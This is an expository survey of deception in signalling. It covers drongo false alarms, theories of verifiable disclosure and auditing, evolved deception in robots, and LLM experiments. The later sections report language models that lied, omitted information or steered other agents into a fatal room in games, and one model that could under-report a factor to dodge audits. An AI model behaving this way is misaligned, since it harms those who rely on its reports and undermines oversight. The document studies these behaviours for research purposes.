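If missing a predator is 99 times as bad as losing a meal, a babbler should still flee even when nearly every alarm is false. But as false alarms spread, the probability p that an alarm is real falls, and once it drops below the threshold, listeners do better to ignore the call. False alarms then stop working until they become rarer again. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it also limits bluffing in the partially honest equilibria of costly signals.

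The table also bears on a dispute about how honest animal signals are. Beecher expects natural signals to be mostly reliable, because receivers would otherwise stop responding. Penn and Számadó (2021) reply in a commentary that theory gives no reason to expect signals to be honest on average, and that some models allow a great deal of deception. The calculation supports Penn and Számadó, because receivers stop responding when a signal is no longer worth heeding, and that can be long after most uses of it have become false.

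Babblers gain from drongos overall because they can spend less time watching for predators when a drongo is on guard. Other animals seem to adjust their trust to the situation. Tufted capuchin monkeys also give false predator alarms when they compete for food, and Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, note that listeners often ignore alarms then. But *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently false alarms became more common as competition increased, and that listeners responded most often at those times. In that species the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress rather than a deception.

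### How a varied repertoire preserves trust

If a drongo had only one alarm call, its victims would soon stop trusting it. Flower et al. count 51 call types in drongos' false alarms, 45 of which imitate the alarms of other species. Individual birds use between 9 and 32 types, with an average of 17.

Two experiments with recordings show how this variety helps. In the first, 20 babblers that had just received food heard four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart. They took longer to resume feeding after an imitation of a starling's or a babbler's alarm than after the drongo's own alarm. They responded about equally to the two imitations, so the drongo did not have to copy its victim's species.

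In the second experiment, 22 babblers heard series of three alarms. When all three were the same, the babblers responded less strongly by the third. When the third was a different type, their response did not weaken, whether the calls switched from the drongo's own alarm to a starling imitation or the reverse. Wild drongos behave as if they exploit this. In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, they changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and more likely to succeed after a failure if they changed it. The evidence for these last two patterns is fairly weak, since both only just reached statistical significance and the drongos chose when to switch. The experiments are more convincing because the researchers chose the calls.

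A drongo can gain from having 17 calls that make a babbler flee, rather than one, because babblers learn from experience how far to trust each call. Learning to doubt one call does not make them doubt the others. In the theory of cheap talk, messages that lead to the same action count as one, so the extra calls should add nothing. But that result assumes that the receiver knows the sender's strategy. Imitating starlings also helps drongos, because real starlings give true alarms, which maintain the babblers' trust in the call.

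Suppose a listener ignored each type of call after two false alarms. A drongo with one call could steal twice, and a drongo with 17 calls could steal 34 times. If the listener instead counted all of a drongo's false alarms together, either bird could steal only twice. Flower et al. suggest that animals able to recognise individuals could defend themselves this way, and that even without this defence, victims might eventually grow used to a drongo's whole repertoire.

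Siberian jays take account of who is calling. Neighbours sometimes intrude on a jay family's territory and give false warnings to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. This defence is risky because a stranger's warning may be true.

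### Does a language need common interests?

If variety helps deceivers, listeners' distrust might keep signalling systems small. Beecher makes a broader version of this argument, starting from the fact that some animals can learn more language than they use in the wild. Kanzi, a bonobo, responded correctly to new spoken requests, such as one to put pine needles in the refrigerator. Songbirds also have many sounds they could combine. A population of indigo buntings uses more than 100 song syllables, but each bird sings only one song, made of six to eight of them. Song sparrows have about nine songs each, yet in disputes with neighbours they use them to convey roughly three messages: a threat, an acknowledgement and a sign that the singer is busy. Even the longest catalogues of one species' signals list only about 25 messages.

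In Beecher's view, a simple language requires the mental capacity for it, a need to share information in many situations, and a sender and receiver with the same or nearly the same interests. Most animals don't meet the last condition. When interests diverge, receivers resist claims that might be false, and signals tend to be displays that are impressive in themselves, such as loud roars and bared teeth. Early humans, by contrast, depended on one another for hunting, gathering and raising children.

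Honeybees fit the argument well. A scout and the bees that follow her dance are sisters who feed the same colony, and her dance conveys an estimated 7.4 to 14.9 bits about distance and direction. Cliff swallow parents, who also share an interest with their chicks, find them in a crowded colony by calls with an estimated capacity of 8.76 bits. By comparison, choosing among 17 alarms takes about 4.1 bits, and if the listener's only response to any alarm is to flee, at most one bit affects its behavior. Animals whose interests agree can clearly use a wide range of signals and still be honest. But Beecher gives these estimates to show how little animals convey compared with people, and has no comparable ones for signals between rivals, so they aren't evidence that conflict reduces capacity.

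The commentators accept that conflict matters but reject the condition that interests be nearly identical. Penn and Számadó point out that humans have plenty of conflict, and that language can be useful without being completely reliable. They also doubt that cooperation came first, since language and cooperation probably helped each other evolve. Wacewicz (2021), in another commentary, agrees that biologists have paid too little attention to conflict, but thinks the real puzzle is how language evolved despite it. People's interests often differ, yet they usually trust messages by default, which Wacewicz calls a "platform of trust". Gossip, reputation and listeners' vigilance might sustain this trust. Wacewicz also objects that Beecher never identifies the mental abilities that language needs. If some are unique to humans, other animals might lack language even where their interests agree.

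Formal models support the critics on the narrower point. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that language-like communication does not require fully shared interests. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* finds that cheap signals can evolve between individuals with opposed preferences if they meet repeatedly.

Even so, a language may be especially open to deception because it builds messages from parts. *The disadvantage of combinatorial communication* (Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2004) compares systems in which each signal has its own meaning with combinatorial ones, where receivers work out a message from its parts. In the first kind, receivers learn how to respond to each signal from what tends to follow it, and they stop acting on signals that usually lead to harm. In a combinatorial system, some messages can keep harming receivers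 even in equilibrium.

Suppose a code has ten words for foods and ten for places, making 100 equally common phrases. A listener gains 1 by acting on an honest phrase and loses 5 by acting on the one phrase that is always a lie, "figs, ravine". Acting on every phrase that contains "figs" still gains the listener (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4 on average, and the same is true of "ravine", so each word is worth trusting even though the combination isn't. The listener could learn to treat "figs, ravine" as a separate signal, but *Every word she says is a lie, including 'and' and 'the'* (2005) quotes a passage from a paper explaining that receivers meet most phrases too rarely to do so. Listeners can understand phrases they have never heard, which makes the code efficient but also exposes them to this kind of lie.

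Babblers judge each call separately, so a drongo can switch to a call that has been more reliable. A combinatorial code has nearly the opposite weakness. Listeners trust parts that many messages share, so a liar can escape notice by lying only with one rare combination. Keeping a record of each sender would help against both tactics, provided that listeners can recognise senders and meet them again.

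Whether deception kept other species from evolving languages is less clear. *Wild Voices* argues that among primates, listeners' resistance to deception limits repertoires to signals that nobody can fake. This doesn't hold for all animals, since drongos fake a large repertoire of calls and babblers still respond to them. Call combinations are also less rare than Lachmann and Bergstrom assumed. *Utterance evolution* (Crockford, Wittig and Girard‐Buttoz, 2026) reviews evidence of meaningful combinations in apes, monkeys, mongooses, elephants and several birds, including pied babblers. In most of these species, the known combinations are few, only two calls long and mainly about danger. So far, only humans have shown an open-ended system. Crockford and colleagues warn that these limits partly reflect how little research there has been.

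Mathematical models by Nowak and others also explain small repertoires, but without appealing to deception. In these models, combining signals becomes worthwhile only when an animal has far more messages to convey than it has single signals, so a species with 25 things to communicate may not need a grammar.

### Separating the channel from the animals that use it

Comparing species can't show whether a wider channel causes more deception, because natural selection rarely changes only one property of a channel at a time. Bee dances and drongo alarms differ in capacity and form, but a bee also shares her colony's interests, while a drongo is trying to take its listener's food. Wasps and babblers differ in how easily they can test a signal and in how much a mistake harms them. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since shared interests may allow a rich code to evolve, or a rich code may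 make cooperation more rewarding.

The blue jay experiment that defenders of the handicap principle can cite did separate two of these factors, by varying signal cost and conflict of interest independently. *Why not lie?* reports that higher costs made signallers more honest only when their interests conflicted with their partners'. Signallers who shared an interest with their partners were honest whatever the cost. The experiment did not vary the number or form of the signals.

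Flower et al.'s playback experiments with babblers come closer to isolating the effect of form. In the second experiment, each babbler heard both repeated and changed calls in the same setting and at the same intervals, so the difference in response came from the change of call. This shows that variety makes listeners easier to fool, but not that giving a species more signals would lead it to deceive more often. To test that, researchers would need populations that differed only in repertoire size, which are easier to create with evolving robots than with birds.

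## What changes when claims can be checked?

A paper wasp that doubts a rival's badge has to fight to test it. Buyers, insurers and software agents often have easier ways to check a claim, such as a certificate, a medical record or a database query. These checks make false statements risky or impossible, but a sender can still leave out information, so the receiver also has to decide what to infer from an omission.

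### How silence gives a sender away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers can sometimes work out what a seller knows even when the seller says nothing. Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing. Nobody can forge a proof.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers of qualities 3 and 4 get more by proving their quality, so they do.
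2. Silence now means quality 1 or 2, and buyers pay 1.5 for it. Sellers of quality 2 get more by proving theirs.
3. Only sellers of quality 1 still say nothing, so buyers pay 1 for silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers end up knowing every seller's quality, and the messages (counting silence as one) carry the full 2 bits needed to tell four qualities apart. With cheap talk, these sellers, like the seller of machines, would have told buyers nothing about quality.

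Unravelling requires buyers to reward every improvement in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the price is fixed, buyers buy only if they expect a quality of at least 3, and sellers' statements must be true but may be vague. Sellers of qualities 2, 3 and 4 can all prove that their quality is "at least 2". Their average quality is 3, so buyers buy from all of them, and the better sellers gain nothing by saying more. Sellers of quality 2 make sales that they would lose if buyers knew their quality.

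This works only if buyers take "at least 2" to mean the average of the qualities it covers. In another equilibrium, buyers assume the worst, so they read "at least 2" as 2 and refuse to buy, and sellers of qualities 3 and 4 have to prove that their quality is at least 3.

### What stops unravelling

Proving a claim can be expensive, either because someone must verify it or because competitors learn from it. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia analysed this obstacle in the early 1980s. In 1985, Ronald Dye added another: the receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence to show. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, cover both with one condition:

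price of silence = average quality of sellers whose quality is below (price of silence + their cost of proof)

A seller with no evidence counts as one whose cost of proof is infinite.

Suppose every seller can prove its quality at a cost of 0.6. A seller of quality 4 nets 3.4 by proving it, more than the 2.5 that buyers pay if everyone is silent. Once sellers of quality 4 prove their quality, buyers pay silent sellers only 2, so sellers of quality 3 also choose proof and net 2.4. Buyers then pay silent sellers 1.5. Sellers of quality 2 would net only 1.4 with proof, so they stay silent and unravelling stops.

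Now suppose proof is free, but half of all sellers have none, whatever their quality. A silent seller may simply have no proof, so buyers pay silent sellers 2.17. A seller who could prove a quality of 2 therefore does better by staying silent and passing for one who has no proof.

| Conditions | Qualities that stay silent despite having proof | Price of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Free proof, and every seller has it | 1 | 1.00 |
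| Proof costs 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Proof costs 0.6 | 1, 2 | 1.50 |
| Proof costs 1.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| Proof costs 1.6 | All | 2.50 |
| Free proof, but 20% of sellers have none | 1 | 1.75 |
| Free proof, but 50% of sellers have none | 1, 2 | 2.17 |

The second row shows that unravelling can still happen when proof has a small cost, which Bertomeu and colleagues prove more generally. The outcome also depends on what buyers expect. If proof cost 0.6 and buyers took silence to mean quality 1, sellers of quality 2 would pay for proof after all. The table shows the equilibrium with the highest price for silence, which is the one that Bertomeu and colleagues' selection method gives.

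Doubt about evidence also hurts honest senders. In the last row, a quality-4 seller without proof gets 2.17, less than the 2.5 it would get if no seller could prove its quality.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to the earnings forecasts that company managers publish. Many of these forecasts contain bad news, which the classic models do not allow. If disclosure costs differ between companies and outsiders cannot observe them, a company with low costs may publish bad news because silence would look even worse.

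### Proof and promises in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how much receivers benefit from checkable claims when senders can also commit to a rule. The participants were 384 New York University students. An urn held two blue balls and one red. The receiver guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random and earned $2 for a correct guess, while the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. In some sessions, the sender could send "red", "blue" or a blank message whatever the ball's colour. In others, the sender could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

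Before seeing the ball, the sender announced a plan for what to send in each case. The plan was binding with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%. When it wasn't binding, the message came from a second choice the sender made privately after seeing the ball.

In theory, a binding plan should have opposite effects under the two rules. When messages are uncheckable, it gives the receiver some reason to believe them, as it did for the firm that committed to a test of its projects. When messages are checkable, unravelling would reveal everything, and a binding plan lets the sender prevent that. The sender's best plan is to send a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. Half of all blanks then come from red balls, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red. If plans always bind, the receiver should learn the same amount under either rule.

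The table shows how closely the best possible guess from the messages would have followed the ball's colour, as a correlation.

| Chance that the plan binds | Checkable: predicted | Observed | Uncheckable: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Commitment moved both columns of results in the predicted direction, but checkable messages stayed far more informative even when plans were always binding. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who acted as if their plans were not binding. These senders proved every red ball when messages were checkable, though they could have profited from silence, and called every ball red when messages were not. Checkable claims therefore helped receivers more than the theory predicts, partly because senders were bad at exploiting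 commitment, a mistake that more skilful senders might not make.

Receivers also make mistakes. Fréchette and colleagues cite experiments by Jin and colleagues in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders disclosed less than they would have under full unravelling. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found that unravelling was incomplete.

### How often must a receiver check?

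Many receivers can afford to check only some claims. Suppose a lie gains its sender G if the receiver misses it and costs F if the receiver catches it. If the receiver checks with probability p, and a check always exposes a lie, the lie earns on average

(1 − p)G − pF

An agent loses on average by lying when the chance of a check, p, is greater than G/(G + F), where G is the gain from an unchecked lie and F is the penalty for a lie that is caught. If G = 10 and F = 40, this threshold is 10/50, or 20%.

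| Penalty F for a lie that gains 10 | Chance of a check above which lying loses |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance is enough |
| 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 990 | 1% |

Heavy penalties can thus replace frequent checks. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives the example of China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the export's turnover. If all of that turnover counts as the exporter's gain, the threshold is 17% for the lower fine and 9% for the higher one.

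Imperfect checks raise the threshold. If a check finds only half of all lies, the 20% in the example becomes 40%. False convictions also raise it, because honesty then carries some of the same risk as lying. If one in ten checks on honest senders wrongly convicts them, the threshold rises only to 22%, but honest senders lose 0.87 on average at that threshold. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), three large language models used a verified record to judge whether a reporter was honest. They reliably caught false reporters but sometimes convicted honest ones, and how often depended on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest".

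The receiver also has to keep checking even when it finds no lies. Suppose a check lowers the receiver's payoff by 2, and catching a lie raises it by 20. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of claims are false. If checks deterred every lie, the receiver would want to stop checking, and senders could again gain by lying. Unless the receiver can commit to a rate of checks, the equilibrium has 10% false claims and a 20% chance of a check, provided that enough senders could gain by lying. This equilibrium is partially honest, like the one with cheap signals.

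Rare checks also make payments less predictable when the payments depend on them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a scheme that pays agents according to audited reports. To keep the average payment correct, the scheme scales up each audited result as audits become rarer, by a factor of 20 if it audits 5% of the time. Replaying the same reports with audit rates from 5% to 100% showed that rarer audits made payments much more variable and left some rounds with no audit.

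None of these checks covers what a sender leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer. If auditors look mainly at the factors the model reports as important, the model can avoid scrutiny of a factor by under-reporting its influence. In almost every test case, setting aside 10% of the audit budget for checks that don't depend on the report made full honesty a better strategy for the model than reporting no influence at all.

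### Random audits of an agent's reasons

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, propose randomly checking the reasons that language-model agents give each other. An agent submits each proposal with a few claims in fixed fields and a short free-text explanation. The receiving agent sometimes checks some of the claims against the facts, and it normally rejects doubtful proposals that come without claims. They call the result they hope for "Explanatory Equilibrium", in which agents keep giving reasons because doing so benefits them and misreporting does not.

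The condition for honesty reduces to G/(G + F) when true and false explanations cost the same to produce. If a false explanation costs more, fewer checks should be enough, although the published formula subtracts the two costs in the wrong order.

In the experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent played a trader and another a risk manager. The trader could state whether it meant to hedge or speculate, whether its risk and its exposure to price changes were within limits, and how confident it was. About half of the trades were just within the limits. Without the claims, the manager approved about 9% of these borderline trades when it never audited and none when it always audited. With the claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. Trades that broke the limits made up less than 1% of approvals.

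Much of this gain comes from the experiment's rules. Bańka and Chudziak had the manager reject any trade without claims unless its reported figures were comfortably within the limits, so traders that made no claims were bound to do badly. They also did not test a trader that gave its reasons only in free text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fixed fields from that of extra information.

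The evidence that audits deterred lying is weaker still. Bad approvals were already below 1% when the manager never audited. Bańka and Chudziak then varied the trader's gain and penalty while auditing 30% of proposals:

| Gain from an approved bad trade | Penalty if caught | Chance of a check needed | Actual chance | Bad trades among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 30% | 0.4% |
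| 1 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.0% |

The audits were too rare to make lying unprofitable in the first two rows, and far too rare in the second, yet almost no bad trades got through. Checking only one randomly chosen claim out of four in each audit also made no clear difference. Bańka and Chudziak attribute these results to the deterrent effect of a possible check. But a trader that responded to its payoffs should have lied in the second row, so more likely GPT-4.1 mostly did not try to cheat, or the manager's other rules stopped it. The experiment shows that checkable claims can lead a cautious receiver to accept good proposals it would otherwise reject, but it does not test whether audits work against a determined liar.

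### When only some claims can be checked

Job applications, insurance claims and used-car advertisements mix facts that a reader can look up with judgments that nobody can verify. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk around these three settings. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and the receiver can use tools to check half of them. A used-car buyer, for example, can check the service record but not how gently the owner drove.

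The sender chooses which facts to state and what values to claim for them, and adds a short free-text statement. Each claim carries a penalty. The receiver can make a limited number of checks (two to four with 12 facts, three to eight with 24), which also carry a penalty, and then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. The sender gains from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round.

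Mahmud and colleagues had five models play both roles against one another. The next table gives their scores as senders, weighted by how much each fact mattered. Fabrication means giving false values for checkable facts, and exaggeration means giving false values for uncheckable ones.

| Sender | Omission, 12 facts | Fabrication, 12 facts | Exaggeration, 12 facts | Omission, 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
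| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Four of the five senders exaggerated uncheckable facts, and three of those four fabricated less than they exaggerated. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims but left out more than half of what mattered. It would rank as the most honest sender if only lies were counted. Its omissions may not have been deceptive, though, because leaving out a fact also saved the cost of claiming it.

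Aggressive lying worked better in the smaller game. Kimi K2 was the most successful sender when there were 12 facts, but when there were 24, receivers caught its fabrications more often and Grok 4.1 Fast overtook it. Grok lied roughly as often as Kimi but was caught much less, and Mahmud and colleagues suggest this may be because it chose better what to leave out. Good senders also tended to be poor receivers, and vice versa.

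Receivers showed little of the suspicion that drives unravelling. In the games with 24 facts, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini estimated omitted facts at almost exactly their average value, like a buyer who still pays 2.5 when the seller says nothing. Because each claim reduced the sender's payoff, some omissions were not meant to deceive, but a sender with something to hide could benefit from these estimates.

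Checking could also cost more than it was worth. GPT-4.1 mini's estimates were nearly as accurate as the best receiver's in the smaller game, but it spent so much on checks that its average payoff was negative. Mahmud and colleagues improved Grok's performance as a receiver by telling it in the prompt which claims the most successful receivers had tended to check and how much they had spent on checks. In the game with 24 facts, Grok's checking costs fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6%.

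To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game under two other sets of rules. In one, the receiver had no checks and making claims did not lower the sender's payoff. Fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. In the other, the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned. Fabrication largely disappeared and the estimates were most accurate, but the sender left out more facts and revealed mainly favourable ones.

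This is direct evidence that checks can lead a sender to omit information instead of making false claims, and that the receiver can still end up better informed. However, it comes from only one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. The version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, so false claims may have risen partly because the sender made more claims overall.

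### When silence looks innocent

In MixTalk, the receiver knows that the sender has all the facts. Casey and colleagues changed what receivers knew about the sender in *Four Bridges*, and this had large effects on both omission and lying. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses 1 point. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds to cast final votes, which everyone sees.

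One agent knows which room is the death room. In the basic version, the others do not know that anyone has this information, so they do not find the agent's silence suspicious. If the informed agent takes a food room and the others spread out, one of them ends up in the death room and the informed agent scores 2. If it warns them, all four agents compete for the three good rooms, and it may have to share.

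Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models as the informed agent, in 392 runs for each version of the game. In the basic version, 73% of runs were deceptive, counting withheld information as deception. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok mostly deceived by keeping quiet or endorsing a plan that sent someone to the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed that room to another agent themselves.

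In a second version, Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew, but not which one:

| | Others unaware | Everyone knows that one agent is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0% |
| Deceptive runs, Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 18% |
| Runs classified as deception by false statement, all models | 1 | 42 |
| Honest runs in which another agent still entered the death room | 88% | 0.4% |

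Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models and stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. But outright false statements became much more common. The informed agent denied having the information when asked in 39 of the 42 runs, and Grok accounted for 28 of the 42. Casey and colleagues suggest that the other agents pressed harder for the informed agent to identify itself, so it had to either disclose or deny. They base this on reading the transcripts and did not test it separately.

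Dye's model helps to explain the pattern. A sender can safely stay silent when receivers think it may have no evidence. Telling everyone that one agent is informed removes some of that doubt, but the informed agent can still pretend to be one of the other three. If another agent asks, it has to lie to keep up the pretence. It could do so here because nobody could check a denial before voting, whereas a true disclosure game would not allow the lie.

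The game also encourages secrecy, because its instructions tell each agent to maximise its own score and label the informed agent's knowledge as private. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in its private notes that revealing what it knew might be against the rules. Some of the silence may therefore have been a mistaken attempt to respect confidentiality, but that cannot explain why some agents actively steered others to the death room. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that deception was a rational strategy here, and that a model may take it less seriously in a game than in real use. Only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour much when the informed agent was told that the death room was permanently fatal, deceiving in 76% of runs instead of 100%.

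Honest agents had trouble being believed. In the basic version, somebody entered the death room in 81% of runs in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95% of runs in which it did not. Of the 237 agents that received a warning from an honest informed agent, those that openly doubted it entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. The doubt was reasonable, since the instructions said that nobody could identify the room from outside and did not mention that anyone had been told which one it was. Once everyone knew that one agent was informed, a warning had a plausible source, and agents almost always heeded it.

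Fuller warnings may also have been more convincing. Casey and colleagues used two methods to make the model Qwen3.6-27B more honest. With one, it wrote longer warnings, and 4% of the other agents voiced doubts. With the other, it wrote one-line warnings, and 37% did. The methods may have changed more than length, so this is only weak evidence that fuller warnings are more convincing.

The channel cut messages off after 256 characters without the senders' knowledge. About a tenth of the 9,753 messages in the basic version lost their endings. In ten runs, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5 wrote a message assigning another agent to the death room, but the cutoff removed the assignment. These runs were attempts to lure someone into danger if judged by what the sender wrote, but omissions if judged by what the others received. Both count as deception under Casey and colleagues' definition, so the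 cap did not change the overall deception rate for these two models. The runs do not show how agents would adapt to a narrower channel, because the senders did not know about the cap and its length never varied.

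## Do agents that start without a language learn to deceive?

The language models in *Four Bridges* had been trained on a great deal of human writing about lying. Robots and small neural networks without that training can also come to send misleading signals, and researchers can set their interests and channels more freely than those of animals. These experiments, most of them from between 2007 and 2023, show how much deception can arise from selection or reward alone.

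### Robots that hid their food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten simulated robots at a time in a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by the colour of the floor beside them. A robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see, and using it deducted no points. Random genes controlled the first generation's movements and lights, so the light meant nothing at first.

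At most eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place. Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the best individuals or the best colonies supplied the next generation. They ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, and repeated the runs with the lights disabled.

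| Robots in a colony | What selection favoured | Effect of having lights on the colony's score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower |

Two honest codes evolved among identical robots selected by colony. In 12 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots using the food code scored higher (260 points against 197), but no population changed codes in the last 200 generations. A change in either the signalling or the response would have destroyed the code before a better one could replace it.

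Unrelated robots selected as individuals lit up when far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots still tended to approach blue light, even though doing so could lead them away from food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first. While robots were still flashing at random, the crowd around the food made that area the bluest, so approaching blue light was useful. Robots could then exploit the attraction by flashing elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

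All four treatments used the same light, so the robots' interests explain why some signals were honest and others deceptive. A signal that could only be on or off was enough for deception. The more recent paper *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* also links cooperation to how closely each robot's interests match those of its relatives and its group.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked the competitive case generation by generation. They first forced robots to flash at random half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food, they gathered near it, so blue light became a reliable sign of food and robots evolved to approach it. When the flashing could evolve too, the information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46.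 By generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

The information never fell to zero, and robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback:

1. When light is a good guide to food, robots approach it strongly, and a robot that lights up while feeding pays for it in competition.
2. Selection therefore favours robots that stay dark at the food, and the light becomes a worse guide.
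3. Robots then respond to light less, so lighting up at the food does less harm, and selection against it weakens.
4. Random mutations keep producing robots that light up, and weak selection no longer removes them all.

In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time. On average, a robot at the food had its light on 13% of the time, so if eight robots are feeding, about one light is on there at any moment. If the other two robots flashed half of the time, they would also average one light between them, but it would be scattered over the rest of the arena. The lights therefore still reveal where the food is, even though most robots never lit up near it.

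The robots that stayed dark were deceptive if deception includes withholding signals. But at this stage a robot that followed the light would still have done slightly better than one that ignored it, so the population's signals as a whole were more uninformative than misleading. In the 2007 experiment, a similar strategy was called deceptive because of where the robots flashed and which robots this harmed.

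### Free symbols in a negotiation

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, gave two neural networks a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries to divide. Each agent had a private value for each item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted within a randomly chosen limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing.

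Cao and colleagues opened or closed two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding because an accepted proposal determined the division. The other carried non-binding messages (cheap talk). These were strings of up to six symbols from an alphabet of 11, with no meaning fixed beforehand. When only the symbol channel was open, an agent had to accept or refuse a proposal it couldn't see. Some pairs were self-interested, and others shared the sum of their rewards. The table gives their joint reward as a share of the maximum.

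| Open channels | Self-interested agents | Agents sharing a reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Free symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Binding proposals | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The free-symbol channel allowed nearly two million possible strings (about 21 bits), while the proposal channel allowed 216 possible proposals (7.8 bits). Only agents with a common interest benefited from the extra capacity. Self-interested agents did better with the proposal channel, whose messages were binding.

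The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol whatever the items were worth to them, rather than using the symbols to lie. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It guessed the second agent's values correctly 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that saw no messages. When the agents shared a reward, the classifier was right 81% of the time.

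Cao and colleagues concluded that agents need to cooperate before a language can emerge, but one of their results fits this poorly. When every game had a fixed limit of ten turns, self-interested agents scored 0.74 with free symbols and only 0.23 with no channel. They do not explain the gap. The symbols may have conveyed something or affected training in some other way.

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) reran the negotiation and reached a different explanation. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything when there was no channel, and adding free symbols changed nothing. To test whether the agents were failing to learn a code, the researchers replaced the symbols with a much easier channel, in which each agent could show or hide each part of its actual proposal. The second agent tried to reveal its proposals,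 and the first agent hid everything.

The first agent did best by hiding its proposals, because it was already winning and earned less when both agents could see them. The agents could not lie on this channel, so they could mislead only by omission. The second agent learned to accept almost any proposal, though in theory it could have assumed that hidden proposals were bad and refused them, as buyers sometimes do when a seller withholds information.

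Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed one rule, so that a deal required an agent to repeat the other's last proposal exactly. Both agents now did badly without a channel, so both could gain from communicating. Free symbols raised both agents' rewards, though the rewards stayed low and fluctuated. Self-interest alone therefore did not prevent communication. The comparison is weakened because Noukhovitch and colleagues never reproduced the fairly even split that Cao and colleagues had found with free symbols, even after weeks of work and help from the original team. The agent that hides its proposals may explain the second set of results better than the first.

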